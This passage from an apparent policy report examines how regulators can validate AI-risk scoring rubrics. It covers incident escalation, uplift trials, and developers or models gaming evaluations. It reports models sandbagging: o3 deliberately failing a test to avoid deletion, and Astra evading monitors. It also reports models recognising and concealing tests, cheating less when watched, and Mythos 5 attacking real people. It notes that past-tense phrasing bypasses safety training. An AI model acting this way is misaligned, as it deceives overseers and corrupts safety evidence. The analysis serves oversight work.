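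Small numbers also limit what a test of one model can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a regulator can learn when a model gives no harmful answers. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts would give none about 0.5 percent of the time, and a model that does so half as often would give none about 7 percent of the time. A clean result therefore shifts the odds towards the better model by a factor of 14. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, clean results occur 59 and 77 percent of the time, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3.

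A longer benchmark helps only up to a point. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds once harmful answers are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur compared eight sets of tests against these limits and found the sets adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt than benchmark prompts do. In Kaur's illustration, a red team succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failure by that team shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable, which would take roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But a red team that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, provides almost no evidence when it fails. A regulator would have to find out how a team performs against both kinds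 of model, but it has very few models that it knows to be dangerous.

### Trying a scheme on past incidents

Instead of waiting for new harms, a regulator can try its rubric on old ones. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did this with a scheme for scoring incidents, which is meant to identify those that need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

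1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing exclusion, such as one for military uses, applies.
3. The incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor scores them together.
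5. It caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm was severe (level 4 or 5 on the scale).
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems.

Gomez and colleagues applied the scheme to ten incidents, some of them clusters of related events, and then varied the facts to see when the results would change.

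| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of an AI coding tool for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network that planted propaganda for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
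| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; a company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The scheme worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as the espionage, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot were making about 6,700 deepfakes an hour, and a single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Assessors caught the problem only because the fourth criterion let them group the images. Many incident rules have no such criterion. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding incidents together.

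Even after grouping, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category. The severity scale has no good descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the scheme has no rule for combining scores. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both were escalated for their combined severity, so the decisions seem to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written scale.

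The psychological harm also had no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. When harm is continuous and worldwide, it always meets the cross-border criteria, so a regulator would have to escalate permanently or not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose a method from banking, where firms track fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, and then count it continuously.

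Missing data caused other problems. The scheme discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If chat logs later showed that a model had helped, the third criterion would escalate the plot immediately. The Russian influence campaign came to light through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that even complete access to AI companies' records would have revealed it. The scheme discarded the school shooting because AI didn't cause the violence, although the company's systems had reportedly flagged the user's conversations. Whether the scheme should have caught this case depends on its purpose.

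This trial is a useful test of the wording but weak evidence about detection rates. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. The trial also had no independent list of correct answers. Even if all five escalations were right, catching five out of five would be compatible with a true detection rate of 55 percent.

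### What hindsight distorts

If a scorer has all the facts about a past disaster and the rubric still produces a low score, the rubric needs changing. A high score is much weaker evidence that the rubric predicts danger. For example, if the systems behind ten incidents all score 2 for autonomy, but so do 290 of 300 systems that caused no incident, the autonomy score barely helps a regulator distinguish the two groups.

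Knowing the outcome can also change the score. Before the hospital's security agent logged in to a supplier's server, a scorer would have seen the setting "hospital network only" and might have given the agent a 1 for autonomy. Afterwards, the scorer knows that the agent could change that setting and gives the agent a 2. The rubric then appears to have predicted the incident, even though the score of 2 was based on it.

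Gomez and colleagues partly address this by asking what evidence would have been available at different times. A regulator could go further and give scorers only the documents that existed on the day before release, mixed with documents about systems that caused no harm. It could also withhold some incidents until the rubric is final, so that nobody can adjust the wording to fit them. Scorers will still recognise the famous cases, so obscure incidents and near misses are more useful.

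### Trials of people working with AI

Researchers can also measure danger without waiting for an attack, by comparing how well people with and without AI perform a safe stand-in for a dangerous task.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a large trial of this kind that Amazon ran on a model it had not yet released. The 527 participants had limited scientific training and wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

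Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count the model's help as material only if it made a statistically significant difference of at least 10 percent of a grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

In a simpler measure, experts rated whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Between 19 and 69 percent reached this level, well above the study's 10 percent threshold in all four fields. A regulator that relied on these ratings would have flagged all four fields as dangerous, while the full comparison found a material effect in only one. A model can give expert advice without helping much if people can find equally useful advice online. But the full comparison judged plans that existed only on paper, and failing to find a material effect in three fields doesn't prove that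 there was none.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skills instead. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use both the leading AI models of the time and the internet completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet (6.6 percent).

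The people with AI got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent completion rate.

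### How well cheaper tests predicted the results

Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a co-author of the laboratory trial writing for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reported a larger effect in computer-based experiments. Among people without a biology background, those with AI were about four times as accurate on written questions and programming tasks as those without it.

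Experts' predictions were no better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the laboratory results. METR reports that most of the forecasters and experts were surprised by how little AI helped, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

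A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND weakens the case that hands-on skill protects the public and that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several options that happened to include the right ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

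Twelve people completed that task. If 56 people had started correctly, 21 percent of them managed the practical part, but if only 29 had, the success rate was 41 percent. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. A regulator shouldn't use the 2025 result as evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

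Benchmark scores have continued to rise, and leading models now get about 52 percent on a virology test where experts average about 22 percent. But Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that models help people as "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". For now, low benchmark scores seem more useful for ruling out a danger than high scores are for confirming one.

### Keeping trials up to date

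The newest trials compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result is a proxy for the danger that AI accelerates its own development, but the pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI.

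Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison for biological weapons. The company tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. Such a trial can at best show how much a new model adds to the existing danger, which may already be too high.

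Trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. Developers launched four new frontier models while the 2025 laboratory trial was running, and the whole project took four people more than a year. The trial's $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect, since the METR post puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still predictive, and using benchmarks for each release in between.

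This would suit a model that its developer can restrict or withdraw if the next trial goes badly, but not one with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A trial can also underestimate a model if the participants use it badly, since determined attackers would have more time to learn how to use it well. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, though pictures might have helped the models spot mistakes.

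### What safeguards do to the evidence

If a developer adds safeguards because of a high score and no harm follows, the safeguards may have prevented harm, or the model may not have been dangerous. Suppose 100 models score above a threshold, and 20 of them would cause serious harm without safeguards. The safeguards prevent 19 of these cases, so one of the 100 models causes harm. Among 900 low-scoring models without safeguards, nine cause harm. Both groups have a harm rate of 1 percent, so the score appears not to predict danger, even though the high-scoring models were 20 times as likely to cause harm without safeguards. The record would look the same if the score had no connection with danger and the safeguards did nothing.

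Testing a model with its safeguards off and then on can separate the two effects. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety filters, so the filters can't explain why AI helped so little. Amazon tested its model, then trained it against the kinds of misuse the trial had revealed and updated its filters. When Amazon repeated the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds.

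That is fairly good evidence that the safeguards reduced the model's measured help. But Amazon retested the model on the same problems it had trained it against, and attackers may ask in ways the trial didn't cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around safety training. The retest also can't show whether anyone would have carried out an attack with the original model.

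Regulators could also gather evidence from blocked requests. Inspectors could run a sample of them on an isolated, unfiltered copy of the model and check how often the answers would have been dangerous. If the unfiltered model gives useless answers, the filters may be unnecessary for that kind of request. For common harms such as fraud, a regulator could also compare models just above and just below the threshold. These models are about equally dangerous, so a difference in harm between them would mostly reflect the safeguards. Catastrophic harms will be too rare for this comparison, and leaving some dangerous models unprotected as a control group would be indefensible.

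### Testing a random sample below the threshold

If only high-scoring models get the full test, nobody learns which low-scoring models are dangerous. In the example with 200 models, the regulator tests the 23 that the rubric flags and finds about four dangerous ones. It doesn't learn whether any of the other 177 are dangerous, so its records would show no missed dangers, however many there were.

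The regulator can check by running the full test on a random sample of the 177 models. If the rubric has missed a whole class of 20 specialised biology models, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 98 percent of the time, and a good test might then expose the gap. Random testing is much less useful for proving that a rubric works. Even if all 30 models are harmless, as many as 15 of the 177 could still be dangerous, at 95 percent confidence.

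At €5 million per test, the sample would cost €150 million. A regulator could learn more for the same money by testing a larger share of the models just below the threshold, as long as it records each model's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards. The regulator should probably pay for these tests itself, because the developers have done nothing to trigger them.

Random samples have proved useful for predicting how often a single model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in a random sample of real conversations with older OpenAI models. They compared the resulting predictions with those from a standard OpenAI test, which uses prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the random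 sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the selected prompts.

The method covers fairly common problems, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving a user about tool use. A random sample of ordinary conversations will rarely contain an attempt to build a weapon, so a regulator would still need tests aimed at the worst dangers.

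### Registering predictions in advance

Williams and colleagues also registered their hypotheses and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use. The evidence didn't support their hypothesis that the method would beat simply assuming each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. The method also predicted that a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Without the registered predictions, they could easily have published the 92 percent figure and left these failures out.

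A regulator could ask for something similar whenever a model goes on sale. The developer would file its predictions, such as how often the model will exceed its permissions, and its method for counting. Six months later an auditor would count by the same method and publish the predicted and actual figures. The regulator should also register in advance which results would count against its own rubric, such as two dangerous models in a random sample of 30 below the threshold. Otherwise it could too easily explain those results away.

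## How developers and models can distort the score

A rubric that predicts danger well in a trial may stop doing so once its scores trigger legal duties. If a score above the threshold costs a developer millions of euros in testing and delay, the developer has an incentive to get a lower score. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test, whether it comes from the developer or the model.

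### Carmakers and French firms

European carmakers used to measure fuel consumption in laboratories, under rules that let them choose favourable conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers used on the road. The gap grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2015, and much of it came from practices the rules allowed.

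From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen illegally equipped diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads, and the US authorities publicly accused the company in 2015.

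A size limit can change behaviour too. Many French labour rules began at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. Later research suggests that this difference arose partly because some firms declared fewer staff than they had.

### Four ways to get a low score

Suppose a security agent would complete 12 of 20 practice break-ins in a fair test, and red-teaming is mandatory from 10. The developer could allow two hours per network instead of twelve, so the agent completes only 8. The developer could also train the agent to fail on the 20 listed networks while leaving it able to break into others, or build a weaker agent that can complete only 9. The agent might also recognise the test and hold back without the developer's knowledge.

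| What happens | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer tests weakly | Testers often miss some of a model's ability by accident. Deliberate weak testing to escape a legal duty is feared, but no public case has come to light |
| A developer trains a model to do badly on the listed tests | Researchers have done this in experiments. No public case involves a commercial model |
| A developer designs a model to fall just below the threshold | Firms do this in other fields. Critics expect it with AI, but nobody has documented it |
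| A model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Researchers have measured this in several current models, although the size and direction of the effect vary |

The agent designed to complete 9 break-ins differs from the others because its score is accurate. The public gains something because the agent really is less capable. The regulator should worry only if the threshold is in the wrong place or the developer improves the agent after the test. Compute has a weakness as an indicator, because developers can stay below a compute threshold without making a less capable model.

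In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared a set of models and trained some of them to underperform. The other team could not reliably tell which ones.

A model can also underperform without such training. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. Nobody had told o3 to protect itself, but it worked out the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

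That is quite different from a model sandbagging in an ordinary test. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that a review AISI published in December 2025 found that models could underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to spontaneously. The review predates all of today's leading models, so it offers little reassurance about them. When testers pushed OpenAI's Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing, which makes the absence of known spontaneous cases even less reassuring.

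### Public rules and hidden questions

If a regulator publishes its practice networks, a developer can train a model to fail on those networks. But if the regulator keeps the whole rubric secret, developers can't tell whether they are required to undergo testing and audit, and a developer that disputes its score in court has no published standard to cite.

European courts would probably not enforce a secret rubric for AI. In 2005, staff at Vienna airport made a passenger named Gottfried Heinrich leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. They relied on a list of prohibited items in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals because it had not been published.

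The obvious compromise is to publish the syllabus but hide the exam questions, as schools do. The regulator would publish the properties, the anchors, the threshold, the testing conditions and some sample items, but not the items in the official test. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose something similar in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They want every benchmark question to be public if developers score themselves, but would let the authority keep "hidden test sets" to check the results.

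Suppose a model gets 60 percent of 200 public questions right and 75 percent of 200 hidden ones of equal difficulty. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 800 comparisons. Models normally do better on public questions, which they may have seen in training, so the regulator would have good reason to ask why this one did worse on them. With 50 questions in each set, the same gap would arise by chance about once in 10 comparisons.

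Hidden questions work less well against the other kinds of distortion. A model that recognises tests by their style will recognise the hidden ones too. The developer can also keep a copy of the questions if the regulator sends them to a model on the developer's computers, so the regulator would have to run the model on its own machines or use each set of questions only once.

Using each set once is practical for written questions but much harder for tests of agents, where a single realistic practice network may take weeks to build. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Replacing practice networks after every use would far exceed those limits.

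A developer also needs a way to dispute a result based on questions it hasn't seen. A court could let an independent expert inspect the questions in confidence, and the regulator could publish each set after retiring it. With those additions, the compromise seems clearly better than a fully public or fully secret rubric, at least for tests that the regulator can afford to replace.

### Whether reputation deters underperformance

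Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that developers already have a reason not to sandbag. Companies use the study's benchmarks to show customers what their models can do, so a model trained to do badly on them would look like a worse product.

Reputation plausibly encourages developers to seek high scores for general skills such as mathematics and programming, but it rewards low scores for dangerous skills. Customers do not choose a scheduling assistant for its hacking ability, and a company can advertise a low score for help with biological weapons as proof that its model is safe.

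Even for general skills, the deterrent is weakest near the threshold. Customers will hardly notice if a model scores two points lower on science questions, but one lowered result can keep a model out of the regulated group. A developer could also advertise the score from its best set-up while sending the regulator the score from the official procedure, which gives the model no worked examples and averages three runs on most of the tests. Such a gap can be innocent, so the regulator should require developers to submit every result shown to customers or investors and explain the differences.

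Besides relying on reputation, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They think weak elicitation is unlikely on written tests because their procedure is so detailed, but acknowledge that it would be easier on tests of agents, which matter most for cyberattacks.

### How often models recognise tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The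 figure counts every case in which the model considered this possibility, whether or not it then changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's figure is lower because it measures something narrower. Investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher meant that this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent.

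The post mainly criticises Anthropic for revealing little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a regulator can't correct a score without knowing whether awareness raised or lowered it.

Models also seem to suspect they are being tested more often than they say so. O'Brien reports AISI's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. Testers who read only what a model writes could therefore have concluded that awareness was falling when it was rising. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that behaved as if it knew it was in a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning.

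The laboratory Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect when they are being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US ones within a few months.

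### What recognition does to behaviour

In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent).

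The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Another worrying sign was that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, even though it cheated in only about 10 percent of runs across a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent of runs on that larger set.

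Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the test measured, so that result may be compatible with this one.

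A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can harm people. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

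Newer models behaved better in these tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator scoring propensity would need to know which, because only improved training would justify a lower score.

### Why propensity scores suffer more than capability scores

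A model that breaks into 12 practice networks has shown that it can, whether or not it knew they were for practice. In a capability test like this, testers can even tell the model that it is being tested and ask it to do its best. A propensity test, however, measures what the model chooses to do, and the model may choose differently if it knows it is being watched.

The figures for Fable 5.2 can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose a model cheats in 7 percent of tasks when it recognises a test and in 34 percent otherwise. If it recognises 43 percent of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 22 percent. If a later version recognises 96 percent of tests, they will measure about 8 percent. The developer could report that cheating had fallen by almost two-thirds, although the model would still cheat in 34 percent of customers' tasks.

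Awareness also affects capability scores when a model has a reason to fail, as o3 did in the chemistry test. A high score is still reliable, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, but a low score could mean that the model is either weak or holding back. Because low scores release a developer from its duties, a regulator should want stronger evidence for them.

### Countermeasures and their limits

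The most useful countermeasure is for the regulator to run its own tests and use the higher result. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose this, but only if the regulator gets a substantially higher result with the same methods the developer claimed to have used. This condition makes it easy to catch a developer that lied about its methods. But a developer that used a weak method and reported it honestly would keep its low score, even if the regulator could get a much higher one with better tools. A regulator scoring danger should drop the condition and use the highest result that anyone can reproduce.

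Under this rule the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. If its testers get the agent to complete 12 break-ins, the duty applies whether the developer cheated or made a mistake, or the model held back. But the regulator needs staff and access to apply the rule. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission can demand source code and model weights, and developers must remove technical restrictions that obstruct an evaluation. Voluntary testers usually get less. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could then review and edit METR's summary.

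Minimum standards of elicitation would limit how weakly developers can test their models. For tests of agents, Hobbhahn and colleagues would require at least a command line, a way to run Python programs and a tool for editing code. They only want to compare models with one another, so they don't ask for the best possible set-up. A regulator that wants to know whether a model could attack a hospital needs a stronger one, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Any fixed list also goes out of date, and developers may treat the minimum as all they have to do. Mills notes that neither the EU nor Australia has specified which methods would satisfy its rules.

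Statistics can reveal some kinds of selective failure. On 200 questions with ten options each, a model that guesses will get about 20 right. One that gets six or fewer is almost certainly avoiding the right answers or has a technical fault. A regulator can also look for clusters, as the economists did with French firms. If ten models score within two points of the threshold, and each is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that nine or more fall below it is about 1 percent. Such a cluster suggests that somebody is aiming to score just below the threshold, but it doesn't identify who.

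Honest developers will trigger some of these alarms, as DeepSeek might have when R1 kept reaching its output limit. An odd pattern on its own therefore justifies retesting a model but not fining its developer.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also count on whistleblowers to report developers that train on the test questions. Training a model to fail would probably leave records and involve several people, any of whom could report it. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only prepares training data might have to rely on more general laws. Legal protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak up. Volkswagen sold its rigged cars for years before outside researchers exposed them. Whistleblowers also can't report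 a model's sandbagging unless someone has noticed it.

Regulators need different tools for models that recognise tests. O'Brien recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable and giving independent evaluators access to models' internal activations. With that access, researchers can directly increase or reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. A regulator could therefore require propensity tests in both conditions and use the worse result. The method is still experimental, and interfering with a model's internal activity might change its behaviour in other ways. Apollo Research (2026) expects awareness to become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at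 concealing it.

Evidence from real use avoids much of this problem. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began requiring new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads. OpenAI has started to track how its models' behaviour differs between safety tests and real use, and a regulator could ask every developer to do the same. But this evidence arrives only after release, and a sample of ordinary conversations reveals little about the rarest dangers. The developer of a model with published weights may have no records of its use.

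Penalties deter cheating only if the regulator catches enough of it. Suppose a developer saves €97 million in fees and delayed sales by avoiding a red-teaming exercise. If the regulator retests one model in ten and detects half of the cheating in the models it retests, the developer has a 5 percent chance of being caught, so the fine would have to be at least €1.94 billion to remove the expected gain. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is that large only for companies with a turnover of about €65 billion or more. If the regulator retested every model just below the threshold, the necessary fine would fall to €194 million, which the EU could impose on companies with a turnover of about €6.5 billion or more. More retesting would therefore deter cheating more than a higher maximum fine would, and it would also catch some models that underperform without their developers'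 knowledge.
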